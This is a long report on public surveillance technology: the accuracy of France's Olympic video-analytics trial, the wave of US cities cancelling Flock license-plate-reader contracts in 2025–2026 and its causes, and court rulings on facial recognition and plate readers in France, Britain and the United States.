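| Movement in the wrong direction | Fairly good, but dependent on the site | The permitted direction is clear, though a busy scene hides people |
| Crowd density | Uneven | People block one another from view, so the software struggles to count them |
| Abandoned objects | Poor | The software has to tell a forgotten bag from street furniture or cleaning equipment |
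| Fire | Poor | Real fires are rare, and lights or reflections can resemble them |

The software did best at detecting events defined mostly by geometry, and worst at detecting those a person would identify using knowledge of the place. An overall accuracy figure for the trial would have hidden this difference, and would also have depended on how many operators used the easy tasks.

In October 2024, before these findings came out, Prime Minister Michel Barnier's government signalled that it wanted to continue using the technology after the Games. After the report came out, ministers backed an amendment to a transport security bill that would have extended the trial to the end of 2027. The Constitutional Council struck it out on procedural grounds, and the government then sought the same extension in a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. Mixed results can justify a longer trial if it concentrates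 on the unanswered questions, but the proposal extended the whole scheme, including tasks that the software had done badly.

### Who could repeat the tests?

Outsiders have less reason to trust these tests because no one without a stake in the results could fully rerun them.

| Test | Who set it | Who held the data | Could an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essex study | Academics, with the Met's permission | The Met and the researchers | Only at new deployments, with police permission |
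| Met annual figures | The Met | The Met | No, because it deletes the biometric data of people who do not match |
| NPL tests | NPL, commissioned by the government and police | The Met supplied the images | Only with access to the Met's images |
| NIST vendor tests | NIST | NIST | No, but every developer faces the same images |
| French Olympic trial | A committee set up under the law | Police and transport operators | No, only a new trial could check the results |

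NPL did the most careful of the British tests, and its independence from the vendors was valuable. But the government and the police commissioned the work, and they had the results of the database test more than a year before the public did. The Essex researchers controlled the publication of their findings, but they needed the Met's permission to enter the control room and could not choose the watchlist or the threshold.

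The Met's images have become the standard British test. National Physical Laboratory (2026) used them again in March to assess live facial recognition software from Corsight, an Israeli company. Reusing the images makes products easier to compare but repeats the same gaps, such as the lack of poor-quality pictures. The volunteers consented to further evaluations of facial recognition for policing, so the Met could probably let a university repeat NPL's work without asking them again. The custody photographs are more sensitive because the people in them gave no such consent, and a university might have to test software on them inside a secure police or government system.

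Live systems need a different kind of check. An independent body could send volunteers, some of them on the watchlist, past the cameras at ordinary deployments without telling the officers on duty. This would measure how often the system misses people on the watchlist and test the officers' judgment under real conditions. Detecting anything but large differences between age and ethnic groups would require several hundred volunteers, and the police would have to disclose the match threshold they used.

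## Why cities cancelled plate reader contracts in 2025 and 2026

Most of the American cities that dropped Flock Safety's plate readers in 2025 and 2026 were worried about who could search the data. This was the largest wave of opposition to plate readers, and test results had little to do with it, even though plate readers are easier to test than facial recognition. The movement began in a few left-leaning cities, and about a year later Democratic and Republican towns were ending contracts on the same day.

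### From Austin to Columbus

Austin's council chose not to extend a trial of Flock's cameras, which expired on 1 July 2025. EFF attributes the decision to residents who rejected a national network used for immigration enforcement. Flagstaff's council voted unanimously to cancel its contract in December 2025. Santa Cruz's council voted 6–1 to do the same in January 2026, after reports that outside agencies had searched the city's plate data for ICE and other federal agencies, according to Santa Cruz Local (2026). Mountain View, in Silicon Valley, followed in February. Michigan Public counted at least 30 such decisions that month and gave four examples, all of them "liberal college towns".

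The opposition spread that summer. In August a Washington Post investigation found more than 50 officers who had been accused of, charged with or convicted of misusing plate readers, in some cases to track former partners. On 26 August, Tempe, Arizona, where about 63% of voters back Democrats, switched off its cameras. Three hours later the nearby Republican-leaning town of Cave Creek switched off its cameras too. The same day, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into Flock, and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, promised a bill against it (Gioino, 2026, *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*). Secure Justice counted 90 terminations that month, about four times as many as in July.

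The Los Angeles police objected to Flock's terms but still wanted plate readers. The department, one of Flock's largest government customers, let an agreement covering 138 cameras expire in June and announced in July that it would not renew it. Less than a week later it was renegotiating, according to *LAPD was one of Flock Safety's biggest government customers* (Rogelberg, 2026). The department wanted to own all the data from the cameras and to stop Flock from sharing it or training AI on it. Chief Jim McDonnell called plate readers "a very valuable investigative tool".

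Cities kept dropping their contracts through the autumn. On 9 November, after dozens of residents spoke against Flock, the council in Columbia, Missouri, voted 5–2 not to renew (Matos, *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety*, 2026). On 2 December, the council president in Columbus, Ohio, announced that the city would let its contract expire on Christmas Day, citing broken public trust after a year of misuse allegations (Focal News, *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract*, 2026). The council in Providence, Rhode Island, voted 9–3 to ban plate readers, but the mayor promised a veto, which would take ten votes to override (94HJY, *Mayor Promises Veto Of Council Ban Of Automated Reading Cameras*, 2026).

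### What the access logs showed

Flock logs every search, including the user, the time and the reason the user typed in. A city that shares its data can also see searches by other agencies. Few cities seem to have studied these logs until residents, reporters or state officials asked for them.

In Pflugerville, a suburb of Austin, resident Sam Aly requested the search log under the Texas public records law. It contained about 1.6 million searches by outside agencies, according to *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* (Petrovich, 2026). More than 400 agencies had used the city's system, although only 83 were authorised, according to the ACLU's *Fight Creepy ALPR Cameras*. The city manager had staff cover the lenses before the council voted, and on 25 August the council unanimously ended the contract.

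Mountain View's police chief, Mike Canfield, announced that unauthorised agencies had searched the city's plate data for more than a year, then switched off the cameras. The council voted unanimously to end the contract the month after his announcement, according to San José Spotlight (2026).

Some of this access came through settings that cities had not chosen. Officials in Oxnard, California, found that Flock had enabled a "nationwide query" that opened the police department's data to outside agencies, even though the department had set its system to block this. After an audit, Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias alleged that Flock had broken state law by giving US Customs and Border Protection access to cameras in a pilot programme. Evanston, a Chicago suburb, then stopped using its cameras.

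Flock had insisted that it had no federal contracts, but in August 2025 it admitted running a pilot with Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations, and paused its cooperation with federal agencies. A lawyer for the Institute for Justice predicted that the pause would achieve very little (*Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access*, 2025).

A local officer with legitimate access can still run a search on behalf of an immigration agent while federal accounts are paused. In Denver, a public records request produced logs with more than 1,400 searches for ICE since June 2024. Police in Dayton, Ohio, found more than 7,000 immigration-related searches by outside users. The city had already stopped using its 72 cameras, but in June 2026 it covered them with black bin bags to reassure residents.

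In October 2025, the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights reported that at least eight police agencies in Washington State had shared license plate data directly with the Border Patrol. It also found that the Border Patrol had apparently searched data from at least ten more agencies without their explicit permission. Some local officers had also run searches on behalf of immigration agencies.

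When an officer searches the national network for one car, the search covers every city that shares data with the network, so it can appear in hundreds of logs. Pflugerville's 1.6 million entries therefore do not mean that police elsewhere looked for 1.6 million Pflugerville drivers. The number of immigration searches may be too low, because an officer can enter a vague reason such as "investigation". The logs are much better evidence of who had access than of how many people the searches harmed.

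Tempe audited its system each month and found no misuse, but Mayor Corey Woods said that although the cameras had helped the police, "the risk of misuse is too great". Cave Creek's officials objected that they could not guarantee residents' privacy once data left the town. A clean local audit does not rule out misuse of shared data, because it covers the town's own officers and the people most likely to misuse the data may work elsewhere.

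By late August Flock had cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven and begun requiring officers to enter a case code before searching stored data. It also promotes software that alerts a department's administrators to unusual searches. These changes would make casual misuse harder, but each agency would still be responsible for checking its own staff.

### Texas and Florida

The state restrictions came at the end of August, so they cannot explain most of that month's surge. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras on 28 August. The next day the Texas Tribune reported that one agency had secretly diverted $30 million from a car insurance tax to a network of the cameras. Abbott's press secretary also cited criminal investigations, including one into a Lufkin officer who faced 100 felony charges over Flock data, according to The Record. Three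 days later, Florida's transport department banned all plate readers from state highways. Governor Ron DeSantis had said that a drive to a roadside store was "none of the government's damn business".

These measures led some local governments to cancel. The Institute for Justice (2026) keeps a database of cancellations and the reason for each. Hewitt, Texas, ended its contract because it had lost state funding, and Stephens County called off a planned installation for the same reason. Panama City, Florida, cancelled after the state ordered the city's cameras removed from state-owned roadside land. Several Florida sheriffs went beyond the order and stopped using Flock cameras altogether.

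The list of cities that cancelled plate reader contracts includes towns that lost their grants but may still support surveillance. It also includes El Paso, where the council voted unanimously to shut down 150 cameras and forbade officials from installing more without its approval.

The states also left cities some choice. The Dallas suburb of Carrollton renewed its contract for 82 cameras on 15 September, less than three weeks after Abbott's order. Residents had objected to the surveillance, the cost and a lack of transparency, according to *'It's the best tool we have.' Carrollton renews Flock camera contract* (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026).

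### How large was the wave?

Several groups have counted the cancellations, using different periods and definitions. Common Dreams (2026) reports the count from Ban Flock Cameras, a public information project, and *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026) reports the ACLU's.

| Who counted | Period | Count | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
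| Ban Flock Cameras | August 2021 to May 2026 | 82 | Terminated Flock contracts |
| ACLU | Year to July 2026 | more than 55 | Places that ended Flock contracts |
| DeFlock | To 26 August 2026 | more than 90 | Cities that moved to cancel or reject Flock |
| Secure Justice | 2021 to late August 2026 | 214 | Terminations, suspensions and refusals to renew |
| Institute for Justice | January 2025 to 22 October 2026 | 284 | Cancelled contracts with any vendor, leaving out pauses and changes of vendor |

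DeFlock's total was less than half of Secure Justice's at about the same date, so the count depends heavily on the definitions used. The lists also contain mistakes. Newburgh, New York, appears twice in the Institute for Justice's database, under September and October. The ACLU's list records the Pflugerville vote as a suspension, while Petrovich's report records it as a termination.

All five groups oppose the cameras or want tighter limits on them, and they look for cancellations. Nobody keeps an equally careful list of renewals, which often pass without debate or news coverage. Anyone who relies only on these groups' trackers will therefore overestimate how often opponents win.

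Flock had more than 5,000 client agencies, so 214 losses since 2021 would be roughly 4% of them, though one list counts cities and counties and the other counts agencies. That share understates how quickly customers were leaving. Ninety cancellations in one month is about 1.8% of 5,000, and at that pace Flock would lose around a fifth of its customers in a year. The pace may have slowed since, as the Institute for Justice lists more than 50 cancellations for September and 30 for the first three weeks of October, but it may add others later.

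Flock says it is still growing. A spokesperson told reporters that new city partnerships in 2026 had outpaced "nonrenewals" by about ten to one, according to TechSpot. Secure Justice had counted 165 losses in 2026 by then, so that ratio would imply about 1,650 new cities in under eight months. The company did not give a number. It may have counted only contracts that expired, not those that cities ended early.

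No one has measured what share of the councils that seriously reconsidered their cameras went on to cancel, though this would be the most useful figure. It must be well above 4%, since most of Flock's customers probably never seriously reconsidered theirs.

### San Diego's repeated votes

San Diego allows a better comparison than any list because the same city made several decisions about much the same technology. It switched off an earlier network of streetlight cameras in 2020 after protests. The table shows what happened next.

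| Date | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The council approved plate readers and cameras on 500 streetlights, against its privacy board's advice | 6–3 for the readers |
| December 2025 | The council renewed its approval of both | 5–3 for the readers, 6–2 for the streetlight cameras |
| Mid-2026 | The council continued the Flock contract | Majority in favour |
| October 2026 | A council committee voted to end the readers | Unanimous |
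| 16 November 2026 | The council withdrew its approval of both | Unanimous on the readers, 5–2 on the streetlight cameras |

In the last vote, the council withdrew only the authorisation for plate readers, which the city's surveillance ordinance requires for each technology, and left dozens of other police technologies in place, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). It did not permanently ban plate readers, so a later council could approve them again, as the council did in 2023. The vote also did not settle the status of Flock Nova, a data platform that the police had said needed no approval. The mayor's office said the vendor would remove the cameras at no cost to the city.

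Much of the case against the readers was already public when San Diego's council renewed them in December 2025. Tamrat reported that outside agencies had searched the city's data nearly 13,000 times without authorisation over about three weeks from 29 December 2023. The Dispute Index includes ICE and the Border Patrol among those agencies, though Bremer's earlier report said the setting opened the data to other California agencies. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board had told the council that Flock and the police were breaking the ordinance. It recommended stopping the readers until the police corrected their annual report. The board also wanted Flock to attest in writing that it was following the city's policies, according to OB Rag's *Will San Diego Keep its 500 License Plate Readers Around the City?* (2025).

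Hundreds of people spoke at the December meeting, and most opposed the cameras, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). San Diego had a documented breach, a critical report from an official board, organised opponents and a scheduled review, but the council still kept the plate readers.

Three council members who had supported the readers in 2025 later changed sides. Stephen Whitburn switched in October 2026 because he feared the data could help federal immigration enforcement. His switch alone would have split the council 4–4, not counting one member who had missed the earlier vote. A committee then voted unanimously to end the programme.

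On 12 November, Voice of San Diego reported that internal affairs investigators had used the plate readers in 2025 to investigate an officer they suspected of a sexual relationship with a woman he had met on a domestic violence call. They had the data searched for both his car and hers, but the search did not show the cars near each other. Location data from the officer's patrol car later showed that it had been at her home.

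Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert withdrew their support after the story appeared, giving opponents the six votes needed to override a veto. Campillo said it "calls the entire program into question". The council president moved the annual review forward from December, and the council voted four days after the story.

The department itself had run the search for the woman, although some coverage suggested that a rogue officer had tracked her. The department said that its policy allowed it to use the readers in misconduct investigations. Even the police union objected, demanding that the city stop using Flock for non-criminal internal investigations. The story of this search, which involved no hacked account or misread plate, swayed the last two votes.

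The San Diego votes help rule out some explanations. The city signed a five-year agreement in late 2023, according to *Three years after deactivation, smart streetlights are back in San Diego* (Wray, 2023), so it was not about to expire. The annual review was due in both years. The cost had changed little, and the police were reporting slightly better results than before.

The reasons for the reversal are harder to separate. The internal affairs story did not start it, because Whitburn's decision and the committee vote came first. But by October residents had also learned about Nova, the ACLU's local foundation had sued, and more than 200 other places had dropped Flock. Any of these could have influenced Whitburn or the rest of the committee.

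### Cities that kept their cameras

Oklahoma City is the clearest example of a city keeping its contract despite misuse. Police there disclosed two cases of officers misusing the system, but the council renewed the contract 5–3, according to *Oklahoma City renews Flock surveillance camera contract despite privacy concerns* (Frank, 2026). Opposition from residents was widespread. The council responded by imposing oversight conditions on Flock for the first time, as Smothers (2026) reported in *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras*.

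San José chose a similar compromise in March 2026, two weeks after neighbouring Mountain View ended its contract. Following a proposal from the police chief, the council voted unanimously to keep the cameras but scale back parts of the programme (KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026)). Mayor Matt Mahan said the safeguards would let the city use the technology "responsibly and for its intended purpose" (ABC7 News' *San Jose City Council approves plan to restrict Flock camera data, usage* (2026)). Culver City, near Los Angeles, also wrote rules on how its police could use and share the data (the Policing Project's *Q&A with Culver City Mayor Freddy Puza on Regulating ALPRs*). Oakland compromised too, by amending its contract.

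Cleveland postponed its decision. In July its council approved a renewal with misgivings, according to the headline of *Cleveland City Council Warily Approves Flock Safety Renewal* (Oprea, 2026). The renewal lasted only six months, and the city plans to invite bids from vendors in 2027.

Other councils renewed their contracts with little disagreement. Statesboro, Georgia, unanimously approved five more years of 54 cameras and other features for almost $1.15 million, according to the Statesboro Herald's *With council approval, Statesboro Police Dept renews its Flock camera contract* (2026). In Missouri, Jefferson City renewed its agreement for 21 readers in August with one dissenting vote (Kaminski, 2026, *Jefferson City Council renews Flock agreement amid nationwide debate over its use*). Columbia, about 30 miles away, dropped Flock less than three months later. State law, the vendor and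 the national news were much the same in both cities, so local politics probably explains most of the difference. Columbia is a university town, like many of the places that cancelled early.

### Weighing the causes

If a single factor explained the cancellations, cities with that factor would usually cancel and others would usually keep their cameras. The table lists examples that do and do not fit each possible cause.

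| Possible cause | Cancelled with it | Cancelled without it | Kept plate readers despite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access or misuse found locally | Mountain View, Pflugerville | Tempe | Oklahoma City, San Diego in 2025 |
| A contract or review was due | Austin, Columbus | Henrico County, Virginia | Carrollton, San Diego in 2025 |
| Cost | Rowan County, North Carolina | Tempe | Statesboro |
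| Organised residents | Mountain View, Columbia | No clear example | Oklahoma City, San Diego in 2025 |
| A wrongful arrest or poor accuracy | Cumberland, Rhode Island | Tempe, Mountain View | Los Angeles |

The best-supported trigger for cancellation is the discovery that someone had misused a city's data or searched it without permission. The main evidence is timing. Mountain View's council acted the month after its police chief's disclosure, and two San Diego council members switched positions within days of the internal affairs story. Both councils had previously approved the same cameras. But Tempe cancelled without such a discovery, and Oklahoma City renewed despite one.

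Expiry dates probably mattered most at the beginning, because a council that opposed a system could let the contract lapse without breaking it, as Austin did. By the autumn of 2026, many governments were no longer waiting for their contracts to expire. Of the 30 cancellations the Institute for Justice lists for October, 21 were early terminations. Henrico County ended its contract months before it expired.

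Only four of those 30 entries mention costs or better uses for the money. Rowan County's officials said they could spend the money on something "more useful". The ACLU reports that El Cerrito, California, will save $315,000 over three years, but this does not prove that the city cancelled to save money. EFF reports that officials in Hays County and San Marcos, Texas, asked for evidence that the cameras worked, received none, and refused them. Cost may therefore matter more when a council also doubts the benefits. Tempe's contract was worth only $80,000, so cost is unlikely to have been the deciding factor there.

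Accuracy comes up even less often. One of the 30 October entries mentions a lawsuit over a false arrest, in Cumberland. Plymouth, Minnesota, cancelled its contract in September, three months after its officers surrounded the journalist Joel Feder over a partial plate match. That stop may have contributed to the decision, but the ACLU lists 11 other decisions against Flock in Minnesota between June and September. Councils may also find it harder to act on a disputed error rate than on a log that lists agencies that should not be in it.

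Organised residents appear in nearly every well-reported case, including the ones they lost, so it is impossible to tell from news coverage how much difference they made. Their effect is also hard to separate from the effect of discovering outside searches, because opponents often made the discovery. Pflugerville, for example, had no public scandal until Aly asked for the log. Some cities that kept their cameras may have had equally troubling logs that nobody requested.

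Support from both parties probably helped the movement reach places such as Cave Creek and much of Texas. ACLU lawyer Chad Marlow called opposition to government surveillance nonpartisan, and libertarian groups campaigned against Flock alongside immigrant rights organisations. But Republican leaders spoke out in the same weeks that cancellations and reports of misuse multiplied, so their statements may have caused some cancellations and followed others.

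Cancellations also encouraged more cancellations. Richmond, Virginia, decided not to renew partly because the network was "less useful" now that other governments had left it. Each departure removes cameras that the remaining customers could search. The police chief in Menasha, Wisconsin, told the council that Flock's treatment of other towns had reduced the chief's trust in the company. The 284 cancellations therefore can't be treated as independent tests of what persuades a council, and many of those in late 2026 might not have happened without the earlier ones.

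Elected officials did not make all of these decisions. In eight of the 30 October cases, a police chief or sheriff made or announced the decision. Most cited public concern, and the chief in Arvada, Colorado, spoke of "maintaining public trust". These cases are evidence that public pressure can work without a council vote. But a future chief can bring the cameras back unless the council has made a rule like El Paso's.

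### What happened after the cancellations

Ending a Flock contract does not always end plate reading. Denver's council unanimously refused to extend its contract in 2025, but the cameras stayed on. In March 2026 the city replaced Flock with Axon, according to the cybersecurity site Breached.Company (2026). Santa Cruz left open the possibility of a replacement when it voted to end its contract. Centers (2026) warned in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* that other companies were ready to take over.

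Some places rejected the technology as well as the vendor. Tempe said it would not replace its 33 cameras. Englewood, Colorado, turned down Axon when it cancelled its contract with Flock, and Albany, California, turned down Motorola. Tallahassee suspended its contracts with Flock and Motorola. For anyone who objects to a searchable record of people's movements, these decisions are stronger than Denver's.

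Cities also have to make sure that vendors remove their equipment and don't install more. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had 16 Flock cameras removed in October 2025. The next month, Flock technicians installed two more without the city's knowledge, on a work order that should have been cancelled, according to Young Americans for Liberty (2026), a libertarian group campaigning against the cameras. Cambridge called this a material breach and ended the contract.

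A city's decision also applies only within its borders. Newburgh cancelled its contract, but the neighbouring town of the same name still uses Flock, so city residents who drive there may still be recorded in the database. A state law can address this more directly. New Hampshire requires police to delete most plate readings within three minutes. Officers there can still receive an alert about a stolen car, but they cannot search months of other drivers' journeys. Breached.Company points out that cancelling a contract does not distinguish between alerts and the archive.

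In Los Angeles, a majority of the council tried and failed to block replacement plate readers. The police commission had approved a free three-month trial of 30 Axon readers on streetlights (MyNewsLA, *Council Committee Recommends Against Proposed ALPR Streetlight Pilot Program*, 2026). On 6 October the council voted 10–4 to review that decision, citing concerns about privacy and data collection (MyNewsLA, *LA City Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts*, 2026). Three weeks later it voted 9–6 for a veto, one vote short of the ten required, so the trial went ahead (Rainey, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*, 2026).

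## What residents won in court

Opponents of Los Angeles's Axon trial had the support of most of the council but fell one vote short. Residents who lack the votes can sue instead. They have done best in France, where judges have ruled whole systems unlawful. In Britain, a lawsuit forced the police to write tighter rules, but they kept using the cameras. American courts have mostly rejected challenges to license plate reader networks, and the clearest winners in those courts have been people the police had already arrested. Much of the difference comes from what each country's law requires a challenger to show.

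### The French rulings

France's first court decision on facial recognition came in February 2020. The regional government in the south-east wanted facial recognition gates at two high schools, one in Nice and one in Marseille, and La Quadrature du Net challenged the plan. The administrative court in Marseille struck it down, according to Biometric Update's *French high court rules against biometric facial recognition use in high schools*. The court found that the region had exceeded its powers, because only the schools could make such a decision, and that pupils could not freely consent to the scans, because a school has authority over them. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, had called the gates illegal the previous October, but the region had continued with the plan.

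In Moirans, the town's secrecy made its video surveillance harder to challenge in court but later helped the challengers win. The town began using BriefCam software in 2019 without any formal decision. A resident's records requests in July 2020 and February 2021 produced letters and meeting notes that revealed the software. The resident and La Quadrature du Net sued in August 2021. The town replied that there was no decision for a court to annul, and that any challenge to its video contract had been due within two months of the award in April 2018.

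In *M. B... et Association La Quadrature du Net* (2025), the judges of the Tribunal administratif de Grenoble rejected both arguments. The documents proved that the mayor had decided to use BriefCam, even though nobody had written the decision down. The contract mentioned only software for controlling cameras and masking images, so nobody could have learned about BriefCam by reading it.

Moirans also denied processing personal data, since it had not activated facial recognition or two of the software's three modules. But the third module could filter people by sex, height and clothing, and follow someone from camera to camera by appearance. The town ran it on footage from 38 cameras, mainly to investigate dumped rubbish and damaged street furniture, and to read number plates.

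The judges reasoned that automatic analysis greatly increases what a town can learn from its recordings, so the town needs specific safeguards for it. Moirans had not defined a purpose for the software, set limits on the type of data, the area covered or the length of the processing, or informed the public. The state's permission for the cameras did not cover algorithms. On 24 January 2025 the court annulled the decision and ordered the town to stop using BriefCam immediately.

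A few weeks before the hearing, the CNIL had told the court that a town could lawfully use BriefCam to answer requests from criminal investigators. The judges ruled on the missing purpose and safeguards, and found no need to decide the claimants' other arguments, including that no law let municipal police use such software at all. La Quadrature du Net's *Justice finally finds Briefcam unlawful* says the ruling contradicts the CNIL's position "head-on", but this overstates the conflict, because another town with a written purpose and strict limits could still have claimed to be acting legally.

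A year later France's highest administrative court mostly closed that gap, in a case brought by the city of Nice. The city wanted software to watch for cars parked illegally outside schools and alert the municipal police. In May 2025 the CNIL advised that no existing law allowed this, and Nice asked the court to overturn the advice. The city lost on 30 January 2026. In the Conseil d'État's *Municipality of Nice* (2026), the judges noted that French law permits cameras on public roads for a list of purposes but has no provision on analysing the images automatically, and they refused to treat that omission as permission.

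Nice had argued that its system was not "high-risk" under the European Union's AI law, but the judges said it would still need a French law authorizing it. The system was for keeping a school entrance clear, and few uses of video analytics are more innocuous, so most other uses should need such a law too. Better safeguards alone will no longer be enough for a town that wants live alerts. The ruling is less clear on whether detectives may use video analytics to search recorded footage, because the judges did not discuss the CNIL's separate argument for allowing that.

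### Why nobody had to prove the software wrong

Under European data protection law, a public body needs a legal basis and a defined purpose to process personal data, and the processing must be proportionate to that purpose. A resident who sues must show that the system handles information about identifiable people. The city must then name the law that authorises the system and explain why the intrusion is justified. Neither the Moirans nor the Nice judgment contains an error rate.

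Orléans lost a similar case in 2024 over microphones in public spaces. The microphones were meant to detect unusual sounds and were linked to the city's cameras. The city called them a mere "air vibration detector", according to La Quadrature du Net's *First victory in court against AI-powered audio surveillance*. The administrative court found that the system processed personal data, because an operator could use the linked cameras to identify people, and that no law authorised it. A deputy mayor had said the system would save lives. The judges held that even if it was useful to the police, it was not necessary.

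The challengers in Orléans could win without measuring how useful the technology was, which auditors in Chicago and New York spent years trying to do for ShotSpotter's alerts. This is a great help to residents, who rarely have access to a vendor's data. But the public may learn nothing from a lawsuit about whether a product works. France learned from the evaluation of its Olympic pilot which tasks video analytics did badly.

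Moirans used BriefCam against fly-tipping, and Nice's software looked for badly parked cars. The courts did not rule that France must do without such tools, and the Nice judgment leaves that choice to the national parliament, whose members have to vote on it in public. The police could still fairly object that the French approach treats a well-tested tool much like a poor one.

Parliament can undo much of what the residents won by passing a law that authorises the surveillance. It had already authorised video analytics for the Olympics, and ministers have since tried to extend that trial. Judges could still review a new law for proportionality, but opponents could no longer argue that the surveillance had no legal basis. The people of Moirans would then depend on a national majority.

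### Two challenges to British police

Ed Bridges, who lives in Cardiff, passed South Wales Police's facial recognition cameras while Christmas shopping in 2017 and again at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018. He sued, lost in 2019, and won at the Court of Appeal in August 2020. Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment* summarises the decision as finding that the force had breached privacy rights because it had too few constraints on where it could use the cameras and whom it could put on a watchlist. An officer could in effect add anyone of interest to the police.

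The court also found that the force had breached its legal duty to consider equality. It had never checked, itself or through an independent expert, whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The vendor would not disclose details of the faces it had used to train the software, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges found this understandable but held that it did not excuse the police. They did not find that the software was biased, but held that the police, rather than Bridges, had a duty to find out whether it was.

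Bridges lost on the important question of whether the two uses had been proportionate. The judges agreed with the lower court that they had, since the potential benefits were large and the effect on any one passer-by was small. The remedy was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, which left it free to resume facial recognition under better rules. South Wales Police did so. The force and the Met later had the National Physical Laboratory test their software for bias, which nobody had checked for before.

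The next major case arose in London in February 2024, when the Met's cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a watchlist picture of his brother. Officers stopped Thompson, asked for proof of identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued that the Met's policy left officers too much choice about where, why and against whom they used the cameras.

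They lost on 21 April 2026. The summary of High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) explains that the Met may use live facial recognition in only three situations:

- at hotspots for crime or missing people
- to protect major events and important sites
- where intelligence suggests that a particular wanted person will be present

The policy also sets criteria for watchlists and requires a senior officer to authorise each deployment after considering its effect on rights, including the right to protest. The judges concluded that these rules fixed the faults identified in Bridges. The claimants had objected that the police could identify hotspots from "operational experience", which seemed to them to allow hunches. The judges took the phrase to mean the police force's collective knowledge, used alongside crime data.

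The ruling covers only the Met's September 2024 policy, not the technology in general. The Met adopted that policy seven months after officers stopped Thompson, so the judges never decided whether the earlier policy was lawful. The claimants did not argue that the cameras were disproportionate, and they did not rely on the equality duty that had helped Bridges. Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The court also refused to admit an expert's reports on the cameras' reach and effectiveness because they did not bear on whether the policy was lawful.

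The claimants planned to appeal, according to *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* (Local Government Lawyer, 2026). By June the Met was preparing to extend the cameras to the West End and Soho, despite complaints that it was "rushing ahead" without regulation (*Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion*, Computer Weekly, 2026). The Met had written a lawful policy after the Bridges ruling showed police what one would need to contain.

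### Robert Williams and Detroit's police

American residents have no general data protection law that requires a city to justify a system in this way. Many of their successful cases start with harm to one person.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at home in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. Someone had stolen watches from a Detroit shop in 2018. Investigators had sent a dim frame of security footage to the state police, whose software returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams as a possible match. Detectives put that photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen only the video. The contractor picked Williams, and a magistrate approved the arrest.

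The line-up mostly repeated the software's mistake, though it looked like independent evidence. Facial recognition selects people who resemble the suspect, so a witness who then chooses the closest face will often choose the same wrong person. Detroit police arrested at least two other Black residents after false matches, including Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant.

Williams sued in April 2021 with the ACLU's help, and the city settled in June 2024. It paid $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone. Officers also cannot put a person in a line-up solely because of a match, which is the rule that would have protected Williams. The police had to train their officers and review every case since 2017 in which they had used the technology to get an arrest warrant.

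Detroit's council had renewed the software contract in 2020, three months after Williams's arrest became public. The lawsuit won limits that the council's vote had not imposed, but the police kept the technology. They also kept Project Green Light's camera network, which the lawsuit had not challenged.

Plate readers can lead to the same kind of mistake. In October 2025 a speeding black Dodge Durango killed three people in Florida. Investigators searched Flock's network, found a similar car nearby and charged its driver, 23-year-old Lindsey Isaacs, with eight felonies. Isaacs spent 13 days in jail before other investigators noticed that the car had no scratches, according to R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026). Prosecutors dropped the charges. R Street, a free-market think tank that favours limits on plate readers over bans, blames the investigators for trusting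 the computer over common sense.

### Do police need a warrant to search plate records?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Anyone who uses it to challenge license plate readers must first convince a judge that looking up a car's past movements is a "search." If it is not, the amendment does not require the police to have a warrant or even suspicion.

Supreme Court decisions support both sides. In 1983 the court held that drivers on public roads cannot reasonably expect privacy in a journey from one place to another. In 2018 it held in *Carpenter* that police carry out a search when they obtain a week or more of a phone's location records, because the records can reveal all of a person's movements. A license plate database falls somewhere between the two, since it records every passing car but only where there are cameras.

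Until recently, nearly every court that considered the issue had sided with the police. In 2024, two Norfolk-area residents, represented by the Institute for Justice (2025), sued the Virginia city over its network of more than 170 Flock cameras. Judge Mark Davis ruled for the city on 27 January 2026 but warned that plate readers "could become too intrusive" at some point, WHRO (2026) reported. The residents lost because the cameras did not capture all of people's movements, according to Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), which supports their appeal. In March the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court whose rulings bind federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, also held that using a plate reader was not a search.

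In June, the Supreme Court gave challengers a stronger argument. *Chatrie v. United States* concerned a demand for phone data that would identify everyone near a crime scene. The Court held that obtaining the suspect's location this way was a search, as Pacific Legal Foundation's *A can of spray paint is not an argument* explains.

In October, federal judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma ruled that a Flock search had violated a driver's rights, the first such decision in the country, according to R Street. A Tulsa County deputy had noticed Melissa Kyle's car on the highway and searched Flock for its plate. The deputy gave "traffic violation" and "investigation" as reasons, but at that point knew only that the car had a California plate, according to Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026). The search returned more than 50 sightings over a month,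 which Hill compared to a stranger producing a 30-day log of everywhere a person had driven. The court excluded the evidence from a later search of the car, in which police had found 91 pounds of methamphetamine.

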